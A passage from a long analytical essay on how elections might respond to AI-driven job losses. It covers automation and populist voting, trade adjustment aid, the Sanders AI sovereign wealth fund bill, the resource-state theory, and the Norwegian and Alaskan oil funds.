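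Using that larger estimate, they calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had barely grown after 2011. This claim is fragile because Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 points in the calculation, and she loses the election without it. An alternative method based on robot adoption in Europe gives a result too imprecise to help. Robot adoption probably gained Trump some votes, but we can't be confident that it decided the election.

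During the campaign, Trump promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which had been lost to automation, but he hardly mentioned technology. Voters who punish a government for the effects of automation can therefore elect one with no plan to deal with it.

In *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) found a similar pattern in Europe, using data on 83 elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016 and surveys of about 100,000 people. They predicted what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region, and estimated how easily machines could do that job. Using people's current jobs would have been misleading, because a factory worker who had lost a job to a robot and become a janitor would seem safe from robots.

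People with greater exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Left-wing parties gained no votes, and mainstream left parties may have lost some. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. That is a bad sign for electoral correction, which depends on people believing their vote can improve their lives.

A later paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the link remained after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation.

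### Chinese imports and Trade Adjustment Assistance

The surge in Chinese imports after 2000 is probably the best recent test of how US politics handles a distributional shock. It made many goods cheaper and eliminated roughly 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, according to a 2016 estimate by Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues. The losses were concentrated in places that made furniture, clothing, toys and similar goods. The federal government had a programme for the people affected.

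Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to give retraining and extra unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Groups of workers or their representatives had to ask the Labor Department to certify that trade had caused their job losses. The department certified no groups in the first seven years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, but the programme stayed small.

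*The China Syndrome* (2013), by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, measures the result by comparing 722 local labour markets. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $550 per adult, while total government payments rose by $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for less than a dollar of that increase. Far more of it came from programmes unconnected to trade, especially medical, retirement and disability benefits.

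The programme's effect on the workers it did reach is disputed. Mathematica, a research firm, found in a 2012 evaluation that participants were earning less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), which relied on some government investigators approving more applications than others. Workers who got help largely because they had a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman's method better separates the programme's effect from differences in who joins it, so the training probably did help.

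Government assistance for displaced workers may also have helped the incumbent at the polls. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition hurt George W. Bush's vote in 2004, but less so in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. This suggests that politicians can expect some reward for compensating people, which is encouraging evidence that elections can push governments to respond to job losses.

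Congress nevertheless let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers expire in July 2022. By then, areas with more exposure to Chinese imports had become more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, as Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). Mostly white areas tended to replace moderates with conservative Republicans, while areas where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

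The largest policy response came in 2018, when Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson, found that these tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, while China's retaliation reduced employment in farming. Even so, people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020.

Boix assumes that failed policies leave voters angry, so politicians have to keep trying. The tariffs suggest that voters may reward a government for taking their side even if its policy doesn't bring back the jobs. A politician who can win votes that way has less reason to find a policy that works.

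Job losses from automation may be easier to compensate for than those from imports. Colantone points out in an article from Bocconi University that foreign competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to do well and make money that a government could redistribute.

### Why people who lose work may not vote for redistribution

Many displaced workers turn to the radical right, even though its parties don't usually promise much redistribution. Elections could offset job losses fairly simply if these workers voted instead for higher taxes on owners and larger payments to themselves. Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why many choose the radical right.

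One explanation for how voters have responded to job losses is that left-wing parties stopped sounding credible. Their economic policies moved closer to those of the mainstream right, and after the financial crisis governments had little money for new promises. Trade unions had long tied factory workers to the left, but automation reduced the number of factory workers they could recruit.

People also tend to blame foreigners for job losses. Anelli and colleagues cite research in which people preferred barriers to imports as a remedy for layoffs even when technology had caused them. In another experiment, participants chose to dismiss more immigrant workers when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring. A party that promises to control the border can therefore win votes from people who lost their jobs to automation.

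The third explanation is that a government payment can't replace everything people get from a job. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tested this with a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, supported by Google DeepMind. The paper writes the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to stop working as

T = M + (N₁ − N₀) / α

Here M is the person's pay, N₁ is the value of everything else they get from work, such as purpose and companionship, and N₀ is the value of what they would have instead if they left the job. Dividing N₁ − N₀ by α, the value of an extra unit of money, converts it to money. If someone earns $50,000 a year and that difference is worth $5,000 a year, they need $55,000 a year to leave willingly, so a payment that only replaced their salary would leave them worse off.

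Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, then raised the offer in steps. About 75% would quit for their full salary or less, but 20% would refuse even 120%. Low and high earners were almost equally likely to refuse.

Jacobs also sorted respondents by what they valued most about work. A third put purpose and learning first, 26% pay and benefits, 23% the company of others and 17% status. These shares probably understate how much pay matters. About a third of those classified gave their top score to more than one of the four, and the tie-breaking rule often put people in another group even though they had given pay the highest possible score.

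Valuing purpose also has a modest effect on how much money workers would require to quit. Jacobs estimates that workers who put purpose first would require between 2 and 6 percentage points more of their salary than workers who put pay first, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a salary of $60,000. For most people, then, a generous income would make up for much of the loss, at least if they could choose to leave. Being dismissed may hurt more, but the survey could not measure that.

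Workers in the survey who thought AI was likely to take their job were also no more likely than others to favour a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. In Britain, where Jacobs asked more detailed questions, workers who valued company at work supported redistribution somewhat more if they were more afraid of being replaced. The evidence for this pattern was weaker among those who valued status.

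These are correlations, and fear of losing a job is different from losing it. But Thewissen and Rueda (2019) and van Hoorn (2018), both cited by Anelli and colleagues, also found that people in jobs at greater risk of automation want the government to do more to reduce inequality.

This is consistent with the voting studies, because researchers can ask about redistribution alone in a survey, but voters have to choose a party that also has policies on immigration, crime and much else. Workers may want higher benefits and still vote for a party that opposes them, because they care more about immigration or don't believe the left will deliver. How they vote depends partly on which parties are available and whom they trust.

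AI may also displace a different group of voters. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI would probably replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. University graduates in large cities already lean left in many countries, so they may be more willing to vote for redistribution than factory workers were.

### Hall's forecast of a backlash

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andy Hall predicts that a populist backlash against AI will start if US unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Hall uses "backlash" to mean demands for concrete and punitive policies, not just a poor opinion of the technology.

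In research on presidential elections, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment is associated with a loss of about one point in the vote share of the president's party. A two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession, Hall would expect a landslide defeat for the Republicans in 2028.

Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose while the economy shrank, and voters might react differently if it rose during a boom. They could be more forgiving because most people are doing well, or angrier because others are visibly getting rich. The unemployment rate also excludes people who give up looking for work, so it could stay below the threshold even after a large shock.

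Job losses can matter politically even when few people lose their jobs. Hall cites research showing that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to neighbours, friends and others like themselves. Someone with a secure job may turn against the government because their adult child can't find a first job.

#### Why companies can't write the settlement

AI companies have tried to pre-empt the problem by proposing a settlement themselves. OpenAI's suggestions include a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Anthropic has suggested Automation Adjustment Assistance, modelled on the programme for workers displaced by trade. Hall expects such offers to fail.

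Hall argues from history that Americans have won their major social contracts through conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while facing strikes and rivals with more radical plans. Bismarck's social insurance is a partial counterexample, because a government that workers did not control introduced it. But Bismarck was trying to weaken a growing socialist movement, so pressure from below mattered too.

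Hall also thinks the public would not regard a deal written by the companies as legitimate. The companies would be protecting their own position, and the people receiving the offer would not yet have organised or decided what they want. This seems right, and it applies even if the terms are generous. A company can also withdraw a voluntary offer when the pressure eases, which is the commitment problem seen in the history of voting rights.

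Finally, the offers are small compared with what people would probably demand. Parts of the American left already want rent control and much heavier taxes on wealth. If many people lose their jobs, Hall expects calls to ban AI from whole sectors, to require workers' consent before automation, and perhaps to break up the largest companies.

Another problem with Anthropic's scheme is that it will be much harder to show that somebody is out of work because of AI if their employer stops hiring, or if a competitor with better software takes the employer's customers. Workers whose factory closed because of Chinese imports could often point to the rival product. A scheme that requires proof of the cause could exclude most of the people it is for, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

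Hall would rather have companies share data on how AI is affecting work, so that the public can bargain with good information. Governments could also pass laws that automatically start measures such as profit-sharing once unemployment exceeds a set level. Governments would then not have to act on a forecast that may be wrong, and the law would already be in place when people needed it.

#### What has changed since May 2026

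When Hall wrote, AI was not among the 20 issues Americans cared about most, and at most 1% named it the most important. Hall saw little sign of a radical political agenda on AI and described labour-related bills in state legislatures as modest.

The political reaction to AI has since moved faster than the job losses. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. In the November midterms, most voters in the exit poll were hostile to AI, and nearly every local ballot measure on data centres went against the industry.

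Unemployment had fallen to 4.0%, so people made concrete and punitive demands without the two-point rise that Hall thought was necessary. This evidence against Hall's threshold is limited, because many people oppose data centres over noise and electricity bills, as they might oppose any large industrial building, and neither poll shows how many people put AI ahead of other issues. Still, the threshold now looks more useful as a forecast of when voters will demand compensation for lost jobs, since they can turn against AI for other reasons well before then.

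### How fast would correction have to be?

Past governments usually took years to respond to large job losses, and sometimes generations.

| Shock | Major response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Luddite attacks, 1811 | British unemployment insurance, 1911 | 100 years |
| Wall Street crash, 1929 | US Social Security Act, 1935 | 6 years |
| China's entry to the World Trade Organization, 2001 | US tariffs on Chinese goods, 2018 | 17 years |
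| Pandemic layoffs, March 2020 | US emergency unemployment payments, March 2020 | A few weeks |

Governments also take time to start paying benefits after a law passes. Britain paid its first unemployment benefits in January 1913, 13 months after the National Insurance Act. The Social Security Act of 1935 created unemployment insurance across the United States, but most states did not start paying benefits until 1938 or later. In Germany, democracy collapsed before the government could repair the damage from the Great Depression.

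Whether governments have enough time to respond to AI job losses depends on which forecast is right. A two-point rise in US unemployment would mean about 3.4 million more people out of work. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminates a net 16,000 jobs each month. At that rate, reaching 3.4 million would take almost 18 years. Even the slower corrections in the table might keep up with losses at that pace.

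Amodei warns of 10–20% unemployment within five years. If unemployment rose steadily from today's 4%, it would reach Hall's threshold in 20 months on the way to 10%, and in less than eight months on the way to 20%. Congressional elections come every two years, so voters might not get a chance to change the government until the shock was well under way. By contrast, Hall notes that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030, two points above the current rate, even if AI progress is rapid.

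The pandemic showed that a government can act quickly when it wants to. US unemployment rose from 3.5% to nearly 15% in two months, and Congress responded by adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits. So electoral correction can sometimes keep up with an abrupt shock, though Boix's condition might suggest otherwise. But almost everyone expected the emergency to end, few people blamed the unemployed, and Congress borrowed the money. It would be harder to agree on payments that might last for decades and would have to be funded through taxes.

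Rich countries also have a system that pays people as soon as they lose their jobs, which Britain lacked in 1830. In most US states, regular unemployment benefits last for up to 26 weeks and replace less than half of a typical worker's wage. Congress would therefore have about six months to agree on something more permanent before the first large group of displaced workers used up their benefits.

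## Public funds, dividends and the source of state revenue

One way to make support permanent is a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or dividends to citizens. In 2026, Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and Donald Trump all spoke in favour of giving the public a stake in AI companies. A fund could keep paying people after they stopped earning wages. But it would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on its people's work, and many political scientists think such income from oil has helped dictators stay in power.

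### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the most detailed plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would give new shares rather than cash to a public fund until the government held half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would cut its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%.

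Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company could owe the fund smaller amounts of stock later. If it gave its employees 10 million new shares, it would have to issue another 10 million to the fund. The fund would also get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

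A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on each company's board. Its goals would be workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its representatives could legally put these ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. Sanders told reporters that it could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

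The bill would therefore give the state a large part of the industry's intellectual power as well as its income. It limits each party to four of the seven seats, and the president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the president would choose all seven from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that held the presidency and both houses could take four seats, fill the other three with sympathetic independents, and so control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

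David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes for a similar reason. He warned that direct ownership could merge the state with the industry and lead to surveillance of the whole population, as 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a Chinese news article. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries about competition. US law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies, yet the commission's representatives would sit on all the companies' boards under the same instructions. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

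Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses. Sanders plans to introduce several AI bills in 2027, but Trump can veto them, as McQue (2026) notes in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

### What the dividend would be worth

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), wrongly describes the annual payment as monthly. To pay $1,000 a month at the same 5% rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion.

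The bill doesn't guarantee anyone $1,000, however. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value over the year, minus running costs, but Congress would have to pass a law each year before the fund paid anything. Congress could use the money for direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. Because the average covers only one year, a crash in AI shares would quickly cut the payment.

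The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. To provide $350 billion for the fund, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would hold the other half of the shares. Together, all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024, roughly 1.2% of their value.

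| Fund | Value | Annual payout | Payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% stake in the same companies | $0.7 trillion | 5% | $103 |
| Sanders's fund, if AI companies paid ordinary dividends | $7 trillion | 1.2% | $247 |
| Sanders's fund, as advertised | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,029 |
| Sanders's fund, if its shares rose tenfold | $70 trillion | 5% | $10,294 |
| A fund that could replace all US wages | $240 trillion | 5% | $35,294 |

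The median full-time US worker earned roughly $62,000 in 2025, so $1,029 is a little over four days' pay. A family of four that lost its only wage would get about $4,100 a year. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in total in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. The fund's $350 billion would replace less than 3% of that.

This comparison is a little unfair to Sanders, because the fund would grow as AI companies grew. If machines took over most work, the companies that owned them might be worth many times what they are today, and the dividend would rise as wages fell. The bill also covers chips and data centres, where Growiec and colleagues expect most of the income to go.

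Competition could keep profits low even if AI replaced most workers. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, where profits are only 1% of $40 trillion in sales, the public's half of those profits would be $200 billion a year, or $588 per American. The rest of the gains would go to customers as lower prices, which are little help to somebody with no income. A fund that owned shares in the whole economy would be safer than one that depended on a single industry.

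### Other proposals in 2025 and 2026

Elizabeth Warren and Greg Casar would tax AI companies in cash. Warren wants to tax the energy that data centres use (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026) and the wealth of AI billionaires (Broadband Breakfast, *Elizabeth Warren*, 2026). She argues that the money could pay for universal health care if millions of people lost their jobs (quoted in Common Dreams). Many Americans get health insurance from their employer, so universal health care might be worth much more than $1,000 to them.

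In The American Prospect, Casar proposed a tax on tokens to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's. The two aims partly conflict, because a tax that stopped companies from using AI would raise little money. The jobs programme would keep people in work, which a dividend would not. But workers in public jobs have bargaining power only if the government needs their work. Warren and Casar published their plans as articles in May 2026, and neither had become law by December.

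In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, as Fortune (2026) reports. The paper left open how to pay for the fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that large companies hand over 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. At that rate the public would own half of each company after about 27 years.

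Altman has since proposed that OpenAI give 5% of its shares to a national fund and that its competitors do the same. Based on the table's figures, such a fund could pay about $100 a year. Prospect suspects that Altman may see 5% as a cheap way to avoid regulation. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". By June, the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants.

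The Sanders bill overstates Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund by listing the company among those that have proposed one. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collects nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside economists, and says they do not necessarily represent the company's positions. It suggests wealth funds only for scenarios with dramatic job losses. It also says taxes on tokens and computing power deserve serious study, although they would reduce Anthropic's revenue.

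Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) recommends investment accounts for all Americans, which governments could fund partly with shares in AI companies. It lists basic income and AI wealth funds only as candidates for a time when unemployment exceeds historical peaks. But if the state waited for record unemployment before buying a stake in AI companies, it would have to pay far more, because the companies would already be enormously valuable. Anthropic makes a similar argument for starting the investment accounts early.

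In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund might make large donations or pay particular groups directly. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, Anthropic would own the fund and had yet to announce how it would be governed. Citizens would have no legal claim to a payment and no vote on who gets one. Hall's objection to settlements that companies write themselves also applies here.

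In June 2026, Trump told reporters that companies could give "pieces" to the American public, making it a partner. No legal mechanism for this existed at the time, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The closest precedent is Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. Asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. TVN24's *Trump chce, by firmy płaciły "dywidendę" za centra danych* reports that in October he also suggested data centres pay a "dividend" to nearby communities, but gave no details. None of these proposals had become a formal plan by December.

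### The resource-state objection

If any of these plans grew large enough to replace wages, the government would get most of its income from machines. The theory of the resource state predicts that such a government would stop listening to its people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy set out an early version of the theory in 1970, using Iran as the main example.

Most governments get their money by taxing wages, sales and profits, so they need people to work and trade, and to pay without too much resistance. In return, taxpayers demand some control over how the government spends. The English parliament gained much of its power by refusing money to kings who needed it for wars.

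Oil weakens this exchange because a few thousand workers can produce most of the state's income. In Kuwait, oil provides around 90% of government revenue. A ruler with this kind of income can keep taxes low, give supporters well-paid public jobs, and hire enough police to control everyone else. People have less reason to demand a say in government and find it harder to get one.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. Their argument has four main premises:

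1. AI will become able to do most work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Governments and companies now invest in people, for example through schools and health care, largely because productive people make them richer and stronger.
3. Once their income comes from AI, they will have much less reason to make these investments.
4. People whom nobody needs will also lose the power to insist on them.

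They conclude that laws and institutions alone cannot protect people for long, because those with power would gain by weakening those protections. A generous dividend does not solve this problem, since the government paying it would still not need the people who receive it.

The second premise is the weakest. The United States spends about a third of its federal budget on Social Security and Medicare, which mostly support retired people. Politicians fund these programs largely because pensioners vote, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old, not to make pensioners more productive. Voters can therefore win support for people who no longer work, at least while the powerful accept election results.

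But pensioners live in a society that still depends on workers, many of whom want to protect their own future pensions. Premise four concerns a society in which nobody has that leverage. A ruler with advanced AI might not even need the human soldiers and police that a ruler with oil still depends on. Full automation could therefore make the problem worse than it has been in any resource state.

AI wealth may also affect politics differently from oil wealth because private companies own most advanced AI, while governments own most of the world's oil. A government that relied on taxes from five AI companies would still have to bargain with them, though its citizens might gain little from that. The Sanders bill would reduce the companies' bargaining power by giving the government half of their votes. It would also make the government more like the owner of an oil field.

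At its current size, Sanders's fund would not turn the United States into a resource state. Its $350 billion a year is less than 7% of federal revenue, which was about $5.2 trillion in 2025. The objection applies much later, when the fund and other taxes on machines have replaced most of the revenue from wages.

Drago and Laine would rather delay that stage. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and to spread AI widely enough that many people and small firms come to own part of the economy. They admit that people will eventually find it harder to compete with machines, and expect ownership to matter more by then. The main difficulty is that a company will not keep paying a worker, however good their tools, once software alone is cheaper. Delay could still help, since it would give governments more than one election cycle to respond.

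### Does oil hinder democracy?

Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross accounted for income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil states taxed less and spent more on patronage, they spent more on security forces, and fewer of their people moved into the educated, specialised jobs that tend to go with demands for democracy.

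Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country mainly with its own past. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, or fall behind similar countries without oil. They found no general pattern of this kind, and in some tests oil seemed to help democracy slightly.

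The results differ mostly because the two methods make different comparisons. Suppose an oil-rich country has been a dictatorship for 200 years, while a country without oil is a democracy. Ross's method would count this as evidence that oil hinders democracy. But the dictatorship is older than the oil industry, so it must have another cause, such as a history of conquest or a weak state. Haber and Menaldo's method controls for such causes if they stay the same over time.

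Haber and Menaldo's method, which compares a country with its own past, can miss cases where oil prevented a change. Suppose a dictatorship would have become a democracy in 1990, but oil money allowed the ruler to buy off the opposition. The country was a dictatorship before and after the oil boom, so the method finds no change. Haber and Menaldo dealt with this partly by comparing oil producers with other countries in their region, which works only if the neighbours are a good guide to what would have happened without oil.

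The period studied also matters. For much of the twentieth century foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil, and governments took control of them only in the 1970s. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis and allowed the effect of oil to change at that point. They found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after the 1970s but not before. This fits the theory well, since it is about money that reaches the ruler.

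On balance, oil revenue has probably helped existing dictators stay in power. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies, which is the relevant question for most rich countries. We should therefore expect AI revenue to strengthen today's autocracies more reliably than it weakens democracies such as Denmark.

### Norway

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, 71 years after its men gained the vote and 56 years after its women did. Parliament set up the oil fund in 1990. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. Under a rule from 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, estimated at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since then. At 3%, the fund can provide about $11,700 per citizen each year, more than eleven times Sanders's dividend.

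Norway puts the money from its oil fund into the ordinary budget rather than sending citizens cheques. The money covers roughly a quarter of spending, and parliament raises much of the rest by taxing wages, consumption and companies, so the state still needs productive citizens. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can manage a windfall, but it reveals little about a state that no longer needs its people's work.

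Norway's experience also suggests that a government may protect the industry that pays it. Prospect points out that Norway still issues licences for oil and gas in the Arctic despite its concern for the environment. An American fund would create a similar conflict. If a new AI safety rule lowered the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, a 5% payout would fall by about $100 per person, and voters would notice. Sanders tries to avoid this by directing the commission to consider safety and workers as well as solvency, but Congress would also face pressure from voters.

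The Norwegian fund reduces this conflict by investing in thousands of companies abroad, so its returns no longer depend mainly on oil, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies.

### Alaska

Alaska is a better test of whether voters can defend a payment. The state earned $900 million from selling oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund. The legislature may not spend the fund's principal. Governor Jay Hammond argued for an annual dividend partly because he thought people who received one would protect the fund. The first dividend, paid in 1982, was $1,000.

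For years this worked. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so it had few other sources of revenue when oil income dropped. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022 from $2,072 the year before.

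A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut. The constitution protected the fund's principal but did not require a dividend, so the legislature had to approve the payment each year and the governor could veto it. In 2018 the legislature limited withdrawals from the fund, and the limit was soon 5% of the fund's average value over five years. The legislature did not specify how much of the money withdrawn had to go to dividends.

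Voters reacted by electing Mike Dunleavy in 2018, after Walker abandoned a struggling campaign for re-election. Dunleavy had promised to restore full dividends and pay back the missing money. The legislature mostly refused, because full dividends would have meant deep cuts to services or new taxes. Since then the amount has depended on each year's budget argument. The Sanders bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

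The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the first, but inflation had reduced its value by about 70%. The fund had grown to more than $89 billion, or around $120,000 per resident. A 5% payout would be about $6,000 a person, so most of what the fund can provide now pays for government. Residents still benefit from schools and roads, but they no longer have a predictable income from the fund.

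Alaska's politicians cut the dividend without weakening democracy, and voters had several chances to replace them. This suggests that a dividend can be cut even where elections work. A government paying an AI dividend would face a harder version of Alaska's choice between the dividend and public services, because a family that had lost its wages would need both.

Sanders's dividend would have even less protection than Alaska's. It too would need approval every year, and a later Congress could also spend the principal, because only an ordinary law would protect the fund.

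### Income or ownership

Boix has doubts about a universal basic income and makes a case for universal basic capital. Both can provide the same income. A $7 trillion fund could pay everyone $1,029 a year, or the government could divide it into personal stakes of about $20,600 each, which would earn the same amount at 5%. The two differ politically in who controls the assets and how a later government could take them away.

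A basic income large enough to live on is expensive. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than three-quarters of current federal revenue. A basic income also divides voters into those who pay for it and those who live on it. A government could cut its real value just by not raising payments with inflation. The government could also threaten to withhold payments from critics, though courts might stop that.

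To withdraw basic capital, a government would have to take something that people already own. Many countries' constitutions require compensation for this, and owners can sue. People with assets may also feel less dependent on whoever is in office. But several governments have taken private retirement savings. Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts in 2008. In 2010 and 2011, Orbán's government in Hungary threatened the future state pensions of about three million people to make them move their pension savings to the state, and nearly all did.

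People can also lose their capital by selling it. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply during a severe economic crisis, and a small group of businessmen acquired much of the country's industry. This is why Growiec and colleagues want stakes that nobody can sell. Such a stake is safer from speculators, but the owner can't use it in an emergency or move it abroad, and somebody has to manage it. If the state manages it, basic capital starts to resemble a basic income paid through individual accounts.

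Voting rights are another problem. If 340 million people each owned a small stake, hardly any would study shareholder meeting agendas. They would probably leave their votes to investment managers, who would gain the power that Sanders wants to give the commission. Citizens could instead elect the people who vote their shares, though none of the main proposals includes this. Holding these elections separately from those for Congress and the president would prevent a party from gaining control of the whole industry with a single election victory.

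The United States already has a very small version of basic capital. The federal government has promised $1,000 in an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. If the investment grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. That is far too little to live on, but a future government could put AI shares into the same accounts.

A government that faced no opposition could cancel either system. A promise of income has a commitment problem, as the elite's promises did in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Capital is probably somewhat safer because seizing it is more visible than stopping payments and gives the owners a legal claim, but the difference would matter little if the courts couldn't enforce their rights.

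### What made funds last

Having democracy before the windfall seems to help, mostly because it gives the public control over the fund. Norwegians and Alaskans could already vote out their governments when the oil money arrived, so politicians had to bargain with voters over its use. Kuwait traces its fund to 1953, well before Norway's, and its citizens have received free health care and guaranteed jobs. That did not stop the emir from dissolving the elected parliament in 2024 and suspending parts of the constitution for up to four years.

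Spending rules also help. The Canadian province of Alberta set up an oil fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska, and at first deposited 30% of its resource revenue. It halved the share in the 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987. Alberta was as democratic as Alaska and produced more oil in later decades, yet its fund was worth only around 30 billion Canadian dollars in 2025. Alaska's constitutional rule on deposits is probably one reason its fund did better. Norway's spending rule is only a guideline, and has lasted because the main parties accept it.

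The 1999 vote in Alaska suggests that a payment people defend can protect a fund, but Norway's fund has lasted without such a payment. The dividend may also have made Alaska's finances worse, since voters who defended it were reluctant to bring back an income tax. Under the resource-state theory, going without that tax would be a mistake, because a state that taxes its people has a continuing reason to want them to prosper.

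These cases are few, and all come from economies that still needed workers. They suggest that a country that wants an AI fund should create it while elections still work and before owners of capital are strong enough to block it. They also suggest putting the spending limits in the constitution, if possible, and investing well beyond the AI industry. In the United States, a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so a fund created in the next few years would almost certainly rest on an ordinary law.

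## The case for strengthening liberty and democracy

Congress can repeal an ordinary law, so a public fund is only as safe as people's power to choose their lawmakers and restrain them. This is one reason why many writers on AI and inequality want to strengthen liberty and democracy now, whatever else governments do about incomes. Their argument has four premises:

1. People with unchecked power tend to use it for themselves.
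2. Political rights can check that power even when workers' bargaining power falls.
3. Societies can strengthen those rights before workers lose that bargaining power.
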